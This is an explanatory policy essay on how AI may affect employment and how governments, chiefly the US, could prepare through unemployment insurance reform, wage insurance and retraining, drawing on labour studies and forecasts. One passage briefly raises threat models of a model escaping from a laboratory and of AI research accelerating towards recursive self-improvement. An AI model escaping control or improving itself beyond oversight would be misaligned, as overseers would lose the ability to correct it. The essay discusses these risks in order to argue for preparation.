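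Naam is right that the chart is a poor guide to ordinary work, but the gap looks larger at an 80% success rate than at 50%. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon is probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Employees may also give agents some tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. And a constant gap would only delay the effects. If the horizon on real work is a tenth of the horizon on tests but grows at the same rate, real work is about a year behind (3.3 doublings of 3.6 months each). Naam's more important point is therefore that progress on OpenAI's real tasks between June and October was much slower than METR's trend implies. If that continues, the gap will keep widening, though four months at one company is a short record.

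The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, that professionals have already completed. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded at 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and the best now succeeds at 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Hong tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

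### How many people use it

AI use is spreading steadily but is still shallow in most workplaces. A quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily.

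Fewer companies report a financial result. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% reported any effect on operating profit, however small, and that share had not grown. It is higher than the Census Bureau's figure for firms that use AI at all, so the two surveys must cover different kinds of company.

AI already shows up in economic output, but largely as spending. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates that AI spending added 0.4 percentage points to American GDP in 2025. A new data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, even if nobody later does useful work with it, so this figure is better evidence of investors' expectations than of a transformation.

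These numbers fit the history of electric motors, which factories owned for years before reorganising around them. They also fit a technology that never becomes very useful to most firms. Adoption figures can't yet show which is happening, and profits would show it only late.

### What has happened to jobs

The strongest evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, who called Buttigieg "spot on", Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, covering millions of workers up to June 2026. They found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no widespread loss of jobs across the economy.

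The 19% is the fall in young people's employment in more exposed work relative to less exposed work, not a count of layoffs. If their employment in less exposed work had grown by 10%, their employment in exposed work would have fallen by about 11% (1.10 × 0.81 = 0.89). Much of that fall could happen without anyone being fired, if employers hired fewer beginners.

Something other than AI might have caused the gap. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and interest rates rose sharply at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2025 version of the study, which put the decline at 16%, accounted for shocks to individual firms, so a bad year at one employer could not explain it. The decline remained when they left out technology firms and was concentrated in occupations where AI does tasks for people instead of helping people do them. Brynjolfsson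 and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect employment overall but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. This is good evidence but not proof, because no experiment gave AI to some occupations and withheld it from others.

Other studies find much smaller effects. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey to look at unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. It uses a method called difference-in-differences to compare the change among recent graduates with the changes among older graduates and among young people without degrees. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group. Counting people who wanted a job but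 had stopped looking raised recent graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant rise in 2026.

Both results could be true. A graduate who can't find a programming job may work in a shop instead, which lowers employment in the exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. That graduate still misses the chance to learn the profession in a first job. A household survey also covers far fewer recent graduates than payroll records do, so it could miss a modest effect.

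AI may be affecting pay rather than employment. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 by how much people actually used Claude for the work. They found no effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and not significant for top earners. They estimate a total loss of at least $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. In the 2025 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the reverse, that employers had adjusted mostly through employment and little through pay. Their focus on workers aged 22 to 25, who are a small part of most occupations, could explain why only they saw employment fall, but it does not explain the disagreement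 about pay.

About 3% of American workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion, in a YouGov survey of 1,250 workers commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon and described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). A survey like this can't count people who were never hired, and employees who lose a job often don't know the real reason. Three percent of the American workforce would be around five million people, too few to amount to a revolution in work but a large number for benefits offices to handle.

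The studies suggest that AI has made some professions harder to enter without reducing employment as a whole. That is far from Buttigieg's guess that half of entry-level jobs might be gone by 2028 or 2029. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured grew from 16% to 19% between the two versions of their study, about nine months apart. At that pace it would take nearly eight years to reach 50%, and then only in exposed occupations. The pace could change, and the agents of 2026 are much more capable than the chatbots firms were using when the gap opened.

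### What economists and forecasters expect

The broadest set of forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for the American economy from five groups: academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, people with excellent forecasting records, and the public. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2026) summary, the study surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 proven forecasters and 401 members of the public.

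The median respondent in every group expected AI to become much more capable by 2030, but expected the economy to grow by only 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasters usually assume 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. Over 25 years, growing at 2.5% instead of 1.7% would make the economy about a fifth larger.

The difference between 1.7% and 2.5% annual growth is close to the acceleration Britain experienced during the original Industrial Revolution. By Allen's figures, annual growth in British output per worker rose by about 0.9 percentage points between the late eighteenth century and the middle of the nineteenth. Economists who expect 2.5% growth could therefore agree with Buttigieg about the size of the change and disagree only about its speed.

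Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen if AI progressed slowly, moderately or rapidly. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives the economists' forecasts for labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. That share was 62.6% in 2025.

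| Scenario | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|
| Slow progress | 59.2% |
| Moderate progress | 57.0% |
| Rapid progress, median | 55.0% |
| Rapid progress, 10th to 90th percentile | 45.5% to 61.0% |

Labour force participation falls even in the slow case, mostly because the population is ageing, so the effect of rapid progress is better measured against the slow case's 59.2% than against today's rate. At the median, rapid progress lowers participation by a further 4.2 points, or between 11 and 12 million people at the current adult population. At the pessimistic end, the difference is nearly 14 points, or more than 37 million people. The range of forecasts within the rapid scenario is much wider than the gap between the slow and rapid medians, so economists would remain very unsure about jobs even if they knew exactly how capable AI would be.

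The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, before AI agents broke into outside companies and AI settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Respondents would probably put more weight on rapid progress today. It is less clear whether they would also change their growth forecasts, since many already expected impressive AI and modest growth.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

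The best-known argument for a slow transition is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They consider AI important, comparing it with electricity and the internet, but expect its effects to unfold over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates four steps that forecasts often treat as one: researchers invent a better method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations change how they work. Fast progress at one step does not speed up the others. A model may pass a law exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions, and their firms still have to reorganise to use it. The paper predicts that caution and regulation will keep adoption slow in medicine and other areas where errors can kill. It also predicts that people will stay in charge of AI, and that much of future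 work will consist of directing and checking it.

The economic evidence since then has mostly supported their view. AI capabilities have improved enormously, but only 16% of employees use AI daily at work, and the share of companies reporting any effect on profit is flat. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review the models' weakness on METR's open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

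Critics reply that adoption doesn't have to wait for institutions. Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that professionals were already using chatbots in serious work without anyone's approval. That is a reason to shorten the estimate of decades, but Gallup's figures suggest that adoption still takes longer than months.

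The more serious reply is that some dangers don't depend on adoption, such as a model escaping from a laboratory or helping someone attack a power grid. An AI company can also use its own models to build better ones while the rest of the economy carries on as before. METR studied this at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities there were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes METR's view that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration, and infers that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. That inference is a simple extrapolation, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's report, but slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not prevent recursive self-improvement.

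Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger for jobs than for safety. They oppose drastic restrictions based on forecasts of superintelligence, but they do want governments to invest in resilience, which means making society better able to withstand misuse and accidents whatever form these take.

### Preparing without agreeing on the forecast

Governments don't need to settle this disagreement before they act. A measure is worth adopting when

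probability of the change × loss the measure would avoid > cost of the measure

The middle term is the loss that the measure would *avoid*, which can be much smaller than the total loss. A disaster that a programme could not prevent or soften is no reason to pay for the programme. The cost also includes more than public money. A pause in AI development, for example, would delay any medicines that AI might have helped find.

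A government can wait for the first clear sign of a change before preparing if the time between that sign and the damage (the warning time) is longer than the time it needs to prepare (the lead time). It then spends nothing if the change never comes. If the warning time is shorter, the government has to start preparing before it knows whether the change will come.

The numbers in this example are invented. A government is considering a system to support workers through a sudden wave of job losses. The system costs $2 billion and takes 18 months to build. There is a 10% chance of such a wave in the next several years, and the system would prevent $40 billion of harm if it were ready in time, or $10 billion if it were late. The government could instead spend $0.3 billion now on the parts that take longest, such as software, legal powers and a core of trained staff, which would leave $1.7 billion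 of work that takes six months.

| Choice | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Build everything now | 0.1 × 40 − 2 = $2.0 billion |
| Wait, and the warning is long enough | 0.1 × (40 − 2) = $3.8 billion |
| Wait, and the warning is too short | 0.1 × (10 − 2) = $0.8 billion |
| Do the slow parts now and finish after at least six months' warning | 0.1 × (40 − 1.7) − 0.3 = $3.5 billion |

Building now is worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance of the wave above 5%, because 5% of $40 billion is $2 billion. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% and someone who thinks it is 60% can therefore support the same programme. Waiting is better than building everything now only if the chance of a long enough warning is above 40%. Doing the slow parts first shortens the lead time, so it is far safer than waiting and nearly as good even when there is plenty of warning.

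The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows the probabilities. It is also easy to abuse, because anyone can justify any expense by multiplying a tiny probability by the end of the world. A reasonable safeguard is to ask for evidence that a measure would reduce the loss. Such evidence would be hard to provide for building every citizen a bunker, but might not be for setting up a team that can test dangerous models.

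Warning times also differ by subject. Payroll data showed signs of trouble for young workers in August 2025, and a year later there was still no general loss of jobs, so governments have had more than a year of warning about employment. Dangerous capabilities may emerge with much less warning. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a model could go from failing at a dangerous task to doing it reliably between two committee meetings, and nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. This is a reason to start earlier on oversight than on income support, even for someone who thinks mass unemployment is the more likely problem.

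Some measures are worth having whichever forecast is right, because they are cheap or help with existing problems. Others would be wasteful or harmful if the change never came.

| Measure | When to act | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent data on AI use, hiring and pay | Now | It costs little, and every later decision depends on it |
| Systems that can pay benefits quickly | Now | They take years to build and would help in any recession |
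| Staff who can test advanced models | Now | Expertise is slow to build, and AI-assisted attacks are already happening |
| Years of income support for displaced workers | At a trigger | It is very expensive, and total employment has held up so far |
| Limits on training the most powerful models | Legal powers now, limits at a trigger | Limits would be costly if the danger is small, but a new law could take longer than the warning |

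People who want to stop the most advanced work would object to the last row. They think the danger is close enough, and the warning uncertain enough, that limits should start now. Their position is consistent with the rule, given their estimates of the probability and the warning time. Someone who expects a decade of visible, gradual progress could apply the same rule and prefer to wait.

A trigger for government action needs an indicator that detects the change early enough to respond. A government that waited for the national jobless rate to rise would have missed the 19% gap among young workers, and waiting for a model to cause serious damage would leave no warning time.

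## Preparation for lost jobs and income

The United States already has a rule that lengthens unemployment benefits when many people are out of work, but it rarely takes effect. Many of the people AI seems to be affecting first, such as graduates who can't find a first job, can't claim benefits. Senate Democrats published a plan in October 2026 that would fix much of this, though it is still a draft. Some other countries already pay benefits to people the American system leaves out.

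### What a laid-off American worker gets today

Suppose an insurance company lays off a claims clerk because AI now does most of the work. The clerk earned the private-sector average, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports as $38.10 an hour for 34.4 hours a week, or about $1,311 a week.

1. The clerk applies to the state government. Federal law sets the outline of unemployment insurance, but each state sets most of its own rules.
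2. The state checks that the clerk lost the job through no fault of their own, earned enough over roughly the previous year, and is looking for work.
3. The state works out a weekly payment, typically about half of previous pay, up to a maximum.
4. The clerk often waits a week without pay, and then has to report every week on the search for a job.
5. Payments stop after 26 weeks in most states, and sooner in some.

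The maximum weekly payment affects how much unemployed workers receive more than the benefit formula does. Florida has long capped payments at $275 a week and limited them to 12 weeks when unemployment is low. Under those limits, the clerk would get about a fifth of their old pay each week, for a total of $3,300.

Health insurance can cost more than that. Most working Americans get it through an employer, and someone who loses a job can usually keep the same plan only by paying the employer's share as well as their own. The average family plan cost about $27,000 in 2025, according to the health research group KFF, which is over $500 a week. Edwards (2026) calls health insurance the main obstacle to a good programme for the long-term unemployed. A bill that only raised unemployment payments would not solve this problem.

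In its basic form, the existing rule extends unemployment benefits when at least 5% of a state's workers are drawing them and that share is at least 20% higher than at the same time in the previous two years. The second condition suits a sudden recession. If AI kept unemployment high for three years, the share would stop rising and the extra weeks could end while people were still out of work. Some states have also adopted an optional trigger based on the ordinary unemployment rate.

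#### Who gets nothing

Most unemployed workers aren't eligible for benefits, according to the National Employment Law Project's *NELP Applauds the Introduction of the Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness*. The group campaigns for better benefits, but its claim is plausible given the eligibility rules. New graduates have no work history, most self-employed people and most gig workers don't pay into the system, and people who quit usually don't qualify.

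These exclusions are a serious weakness if AI reduces hiring more than it increases layoffs, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data suggest it does for workers in their early twenties. If a firm hires five trainees when it would have hired ten, it has not laid anyone off, so the five who missed out have no claim. They also don't count towards the basic trigger, which measures only people drawing benefits.

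Monroe (2026) argues in *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* that governments can prepare for AI by investing in programmes that make people more resilient in any downturn. This is a good argument for covering new entrants and the self-employed, because they also struggle in ordinary recessions.

### Wyden's plan

Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on 23 October 2026. Three other Democrats are sponsoring it, including Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader. Wyden called the present system "brittle and out of date", according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026).

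The draft would make four main changes:

- States would have to pay more, for at least 26 weeks.
- Benefits would last longer when unemployment is high, and the federal government would pay the full cost of the extra weeks.
- A jobseeker's allowance would cover people outside the normal system, such as gig workers.
- A new programme called Transition Wages would support people displaced by AI while they retrain.

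#### How much more people would get

The U.S. Senate's draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would set the weekly payment at 75% of earnings in the claimant's best recent quarter, or at the state's maximum if that is lower. The maximum would have to be at least two-thirds of the state's average wage.

The clerk would not get 75%. If average pay in the state were also $1,311 a week, the calculation would be:

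75% of the clerk's pay = $983
lowest maximum the state could set = ⅔ × $1,311 = $874

The clerk would therefore get $874 a week in a state that set the lowest maximum allowed. Because states could set the maximum that low, only workers earning less than about 89% of the average wage (⅔ ÷ ¾ = 0.89) would be sure of getting the full 75%. Even so, the clerk could collect about $22,700 over 26 weeks, nearly seven times as much as in Florida today.

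States would have until 1 January 2028 to comply, so some workers might wait almost a year for the higher payments even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. Buttigieg thought half of entry-level jobs might be gone by the middle of that year.

#### How long benefits would last

Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that a draft bill would let benefits last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now. The 52 weeks may come on top of the ordinary 26, for a total of 78, as they did in Wyden's 2025 bill, on which the new draft builds. The Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) lists 52 weeks of *extended* benefits at 8.5%, which start after regular benefits run out.

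Blake's other figures fit this reading. Workers who retrain could get up to 26 more weeks, and the news site Roll Call said that income support could last up to two years, or 104 weeks, which equals 26 + 52 + 26. If this inference is right, the plan is more generous than the headline figure suggests.

#### How many people would have to lose their jobs first

In November 2026 the jobless rate was 4.0%. The labour force was 170.505 million people, of whom 6.868 million were unemployed. The number of unemployed people at a rate of 8.5% would be:

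0.085 × 170.505 million = 14.493 million

The longest unemployment benefits would become available only if the American unemployment rate more than doubled, to 8.5%. That would mean another 7.6 million people out of work, if the labour force stayed the same size. The rate has reached 8.5% in only four downturns since the Second World War.

The 2025 bill had lower triggers too. If the new draft keeps them, people would get some extra help much sooner.

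| Jobless rate | Extra people out of work | Extended benefits in the 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 2.5 million | 13 weeks |
| 6.5% | 4.2 million | 26 weeks |
| 7.5% | 5.9 million | 39 weeks |
| 8.5% | 7.6 million | 52 weeks |

The 2025 bill also had a more sensitive trigger, which would start thirteen extra weeks of benefits when the national unemployment rate, averaged over three months, rose half a percentage point above its lowest level of the past year. The average for September to November 2026 was 4.1%. If that is the low point, the extra weeks would start at 4.6%, with about one million more people out of work. Because this trigger responds to a change in the rate, it is much better suited to early warning than a high fixed threshold.

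### How a national rate can miss AI's effects

If AI eliminated half the jobs in an occupation that employs three million people, 1.5 million people would lose their jobs. If half of them found other work and the rest kept looking, the national jobless rate would rise from 4.0% to about 4.5%. None of the fixed triggers would take effect. The sensitive one would fall just short, because the average jobless rate it uses would be only 0.4 points above the low of 4.1%.

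The unemployment rate also doesn't measure lost pay, such as when an accountant ends up working in a warehouse for half the salary.

The jobless rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so it can fall even when fewer people have jobs. Between November 2025 and November 2026, the number of people with jobs fell by 123,000, but the jobless rate fell from 4.5% to 4.0% because the labour force shrank by about a million. Retirement, lower immigration and yearly revisions to the population estimates could all have contributed, and AI may have had little to do with it. Still, a trigger that depends only on the jobless rate would have moved further from taking effect during that year, even though employment fell slightly.

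State triggers help when job losses are concentrated in one place. Brookings expects AI to disrupt some regions more than others because occupations are unevenly spread. The 2025 bill would have started extra weeks of unemployment benefits in any state where the unemployment rate reached 5.5%, even if the national rate was low. This would work well for a state that depended heavily on one kind of office work, but not for an occupation with a few thousand workers in every state.

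A better trigger for AI could use employment and pay within occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues showed that payroll records are detailed enough to measure these. Setting the threshold in advance is the hard part, because occupations shrink for many reasons and a low threshold would trigger payments for ordinary decline.

Transition Wages avoids the problem by helping displaced individuals whatever the national rate is. But someone has to decide whether AI caused each layoff. Employers may not want to admit that it did, and layoffs often have more than one cause. A bank that adopts AI, loses customers and closes a branch in the same year could honestly explain its layoffs in several ways.

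### Where the American measures stand

Wyden's plan is not yet a formal bill. The Finance Committee calls it draft legislation, and the text has a blank where the bill number would go. Blake thought it was unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled committee. That obstacle should disappear in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate, but most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto it.

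The core of the plan also predates the alarm about AI. The Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Bennet, Beyer Introduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment Insurance* (2023) announced a similar overhaul in October 2023, without basing the case for it on AI. Wyden and his colleagues introduced it again in July 2025, and Congress.wiki (2025) records no progress after the day it was introduced. A reform that would help in any recession is easier to justify when nobody knows how many jobs AI will take, though a sceptic could say that Wyden is using AI as an excuse for a policy he already supported.

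Other members of Congress have proposed different remedies. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) collects endorsements of a September bill that would tax large technology companies to finance an "AI Horizon Fund". The fund would support training, paid work that leads to a qualification, and a stronger safety net. Gina Raimondo praised the bill, but two months later she said she had almost no confidence in a federal response.

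Senator Chris Van Hollen's Ready to Work Act would create temporary paid jobs for the long-term unemployed (Brown, 2026, *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*). About 1.9 million Americans had been out of work for 27 weeks or more in November. The bill is closest to the 1966 automation commission's idea of the government as an employer of last resort.

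In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a more modest bill that would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. It would not pay anyone, but officials would need such data to run a programme like Transition Wages. Companies could still avoid attributing layoffs to AI, particularly if reporting them might lead to a tax.

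| Measure | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Raise, extend and widen benefits | Draft, October 2026 |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Tax technology companies to pay for training and support | Bill, September 2026 |
| Ready to Work Act | Create paid jobs for the long-term unemployed | Bill, September 2026 |
| Hawley–Warner bill | Make employers report AI layoffs | Bill, November 2025 |
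| Job guarantee resolution | State support for a guaranteed job | Resolution, which would create no jobs even if it passed |
| Work-search rule | Require five job-search activities a week | Proposed rule, November 2026 |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its unfinished bills end with it. The sponsors will have to introduce them again.

Only the last measure in the table can take effect without Congress, and it would make benefits harder to get. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026) proposes that claimants nationwide complete at least five job-search activities, or an equivalent, for each week they are paid. The public has 60 days from 10 November to comment. The department wants to make the rules more consistent and ensure that claimants are looking for work. That is reasonable when suitable jobs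 are available, but someone whose occupation is disappearing would have to complete 130 activities over 26 weeks and might do better to spend the time learning another trade.

CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that many of the recent bills concentrate on training. By June, before most of these bills appeared, Brookings had described the proposals as "a soup, not a plan". The proposals do overlap, however. Wyden and Kelly would each introduce a new tax, and both would pay for training and a stronger safety net.

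### Transition insurance and broader plans

The economist Robert Litan thinks the government could protect workers from AI at a modest cost. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) proposes insurance designed for AI's disruption of the labour market. Litan had earlier called for a federal wage insurance programme, when companies were moving office jobs abroad, in *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (Brainard, Warren and Litan, 2005).

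Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at lower pay. An existing example shows the mechanism. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost jobs because of imports, offered workers aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. The total could not exceed $10,000. If the claims clerk were old enough and found a job at $900 a week, the calculation would be:

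½ × ($1,311 − $900) = about $205 a week

The clerk would reach the $10,000 limit after 49 weeks. Unlike unemployment insurance, which stops when a person finds work, wage insurance starts then, so it gives people a reason to accept a job that pays less.

Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024) discusses a study of this scheme, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*. The study compared workers just above the age limit with workers just below it. Those eligible for wage insurance found jobs sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The scheme also appeared to pay for itself, because people who worked more paid more tax and drew fewer benefits. This is strong evidence for its effect on older workers in a normal labour market, but little evidence of what would happen if AI destroyed jobs faster than the economy created them.

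The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centrist Democratic think tank, would make wage insurance one part of a much larger programme. The federal government would guarantee a basic unemployment benefit nationwide, let more people qualify, and extend support automatically when layoffs rise. It would also modernise public job centres. Wyden's draft is similarly broad, and a separate tax on data centres would help pay for it.

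#### What narrow and broad plans might cost

If Dixon's survey is right, about five million Americans may have lost a job to AI since 2023, or about 1.5 million a year. A narrow scheme that paid $10,000 to each person who lost a job this way would cost roughly $15 billion a year. The $10,000 figure is illustrative and does not come from Litan's plan.

For a broad scheme, take the $250 a week that Wyden's 2025 bill offered as a jobseeker's allowance. If the government paid it to every unemployed person all year, the annual cost would be:

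| Jobless rate | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 4.0% (November 2026) | 6.868 million × $250 × 52 = $89 billion |
| 8.5% | 14.493 million × $250 × 52 = $188 billion |

These figures are upper limits because, under the 2025 bill, people with ordinary unemployment benefits would have received only a top-up or nothing, and the allowance would normally have lasted 26 weeks. Paying a million people the allowance for the full 26 weeks would cost $6.5 billion.

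Wage insurance, the cheaper scheme, also covers fewer people. It tops up the pay of workers who move to a lower-paid job, so it would do nothing for graduates who have never worked or people who can't find any job. The allowance would reach both groups because it was open to new entrants and self-employed people who were looking for work, and its income limit excluded only high earners. The evidence so far points mostly to young people not being hired, a problem the allowance addresses better than wage insurance. Wage insurance becomes more useful if AI starts to displace experienced workers.

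Broad plans also don't require proof that AI caused a layoff. That is a good reason to repair ordinary unemployment insurance first, which The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* seems to favour. Congress could add wage insurance later if experienced workers start taking large pay cuts.

### How well retraining works

Politicians of both parties like retraining because it offers work instead of dependence. Its results have been mixed and depend heavily on what people train for.

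Trade Adjustment Assistance paid for training as well as wage insurance. In *Adjusting to Automation*, Meyers and Besanko report that only 37% of those who received training found work in the occupation they had trained for. They also thought that about $2,000 of training per person was too little for skilled work. The 37% figure is discouraging but hard to interpret, because some of the other trainees may have found good jobs in other occupations, and it doesn't show how the trainees would have done without help.

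Better studies compare people who got help with similar people who didn't, but even their results conflict. An official evaluation in 2012 found that people in the programme earned less over four years than similar unemployed workers outside it, partly because they spent so long in training. Luck partly determined which groups of workers got in, because some government investigators approved more petitions for help than others. The economist Benjamin Hyman used this to make a better comparison, and found that workers who got in earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period.

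Hyman's result is probably more reliable, because workers who chose to apply may have had worse prospects in ways the official evaluation couldn't measure. The result is fairly good news, but the benefit faded. If skills lost their value within ten years under ordinary economic change, they could lose it much faster while AI is improving quickly.

Training for particular employers has done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues found that earnings rose by 12% to 34% in randomised trials of American programmes that screened applicants and prepared them for jobs in growing industries. But these programmes chose low-paid applicants who seemed likely to succeed, and a government could not be so selective with a million laid-off office workers. Many of those workers would also have lost higher salaries, which are harder to match.

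David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 studies from many countries and found that programmes for unemployed people had almost no effect on employment at first, and more positive effects after two or three years. The benefits of training in particular took time to appear. If the trend METR has measured continues, AI models would complete far longer tasks by the end of a two-year course than at the beginning, so officials would have to guess which jobs will still need people. They could reduce the risk of guessing wrong with shorter courses and employers who promise interviews, or with apprenticeships that pay people from the first day.

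Training can't do much if there are too few jobs. If ten people retrain as electricians and there are only five vacancies, five of them won't get one, even if the course was excellent. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that unemployment insurance would not be enough for sweeping job losses either.

### What other countries pay for

Other governments mostly rely on programmes they built for older problems. Some of these would handle an AI shock better than the American system would.

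In Britain, an unemployed person with a recent work record can get a flat payment for up to six months, about £92 a week in 2025–26. That is far less than most American states pay a worker on average wages. But poorer households can also claim Universal Credit, which has no fixed time limit and covers new graduates and many self-employed people. Britain's safety net therefore covers more people than the American one but pays very little. A well-paid worker's income would fall steeply after losing a job to AI, and savings above £16,000 would rule out Universal Credit.

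Britain has put its new money for AI mainly into skills. In June 2025 the government announced £187 million for TechFirst, a programme largely for young people, and in January 2026 it set a target of training 10 million workers in AI by 2030. Many of the courses are short and online. They may help people use AI in their current jobs, but they do not prepare people to change occupations, for example from accounting to nursing.

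The European Union has a fund for mass layoffs, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers. It can help pay for training, job-search advice and new businesses, normally when at least 200 people lose their jobs. Since 2021 the layoffs no longer have to be caused by trade, so AI-related layoffs can qualify. A government has to apply after the layoffs have happened, and the fund can spend only about €30 million a year. That is a useful supplement when one factory or call centre closes, but far too little for a continent-wide shock. The EU's much larger social fund also pays for training, and member states pay for unemployment benefits themselves.

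Singapore has gone further in paying people while they retrain. Since 2024, citizens aged 40 and over have received S$4,000 of training credit. Those who take approved full-time courses can also get half their previous income, up to S$3,000 a month, for up to two years. A separate scheme that began in April 2025 pays lower- and middle-income people who lose their jobs up to S$6,000 over six months if they keep looking for work. People often don't retrain because they can't afford to stop earning, and this combination helps with that. It does less for younger workers, who seem to be feeling AI's effects first.

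South Korea already has a program similar to the jobseeker's allowance in Wyden's draft. Since 2021 it has paid a monthly allowance to low-income jobseekers who don't qualify for ordinary unemployment insurance, including some young people and self-employed workers. The payment started at 500,000 won a month (about $450 at the time) for six months, less than half the $250 a week proposed in Wyden's 2025 bill.

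### Whether existing safety nets are enough

The best reason to doubt the need for new programmes is that mass job losses haven't happened. American unemployment fell over the past year. The number of people out of work for less than five weeks, which a wave of layoffs would normally raise, fell by 623,000. Among graduates aged 25 and over, the group with the most office jobs, unemployment fell from 2.9% to 2.4%.

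These figures are evidence against an emergency, because they make it unlikely that AI has already put millions of experienced workers out of work. They don't resolve the concern about beginners, since most new graduates are younger than 25. Benefits that can cover a normal recession may well be enough for a slow transition, in which people retire from shrinking occupations and few young people replace them.

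Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Michael Solon go further in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition*. They argue that earlier programmes did little for displaced workers and raised costs for everyone else, and that expanding them could leave millions of people idle. They are partly right. Longer unemployment benefits tend to make people search for longer, although economists disagree about how much, and some people use the time to find a better job. The evidence on retraining also supports some pessimism. But the wage insurance study is a direct counterexample, because that programme got people back to work sooner.

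Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about AI does not justify failing to help workers now. This argument is very strong for automatic triggers, because the government pays for the extra weeks of benefits only if the jobless rate rises. It would pay for higher regular benefits and the jobseeker's allowance even in good years, so Congress has to decide whether those are worth their cost even if AI does not displace workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues that they are, because losing a job for any reason harms people.

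The covid pandemic is evidence for both sides. In March 2020 Congress created large emergency benefits within weeks, including payments for self-employed people. Sceptics can reasonably say that it would do so again. But many states had computer systems too old to easily calculate a percentage of each person's wage, and they could not replace them in a few weeks, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits. Some people received more than they had earned at work, while others waited months for any payment.

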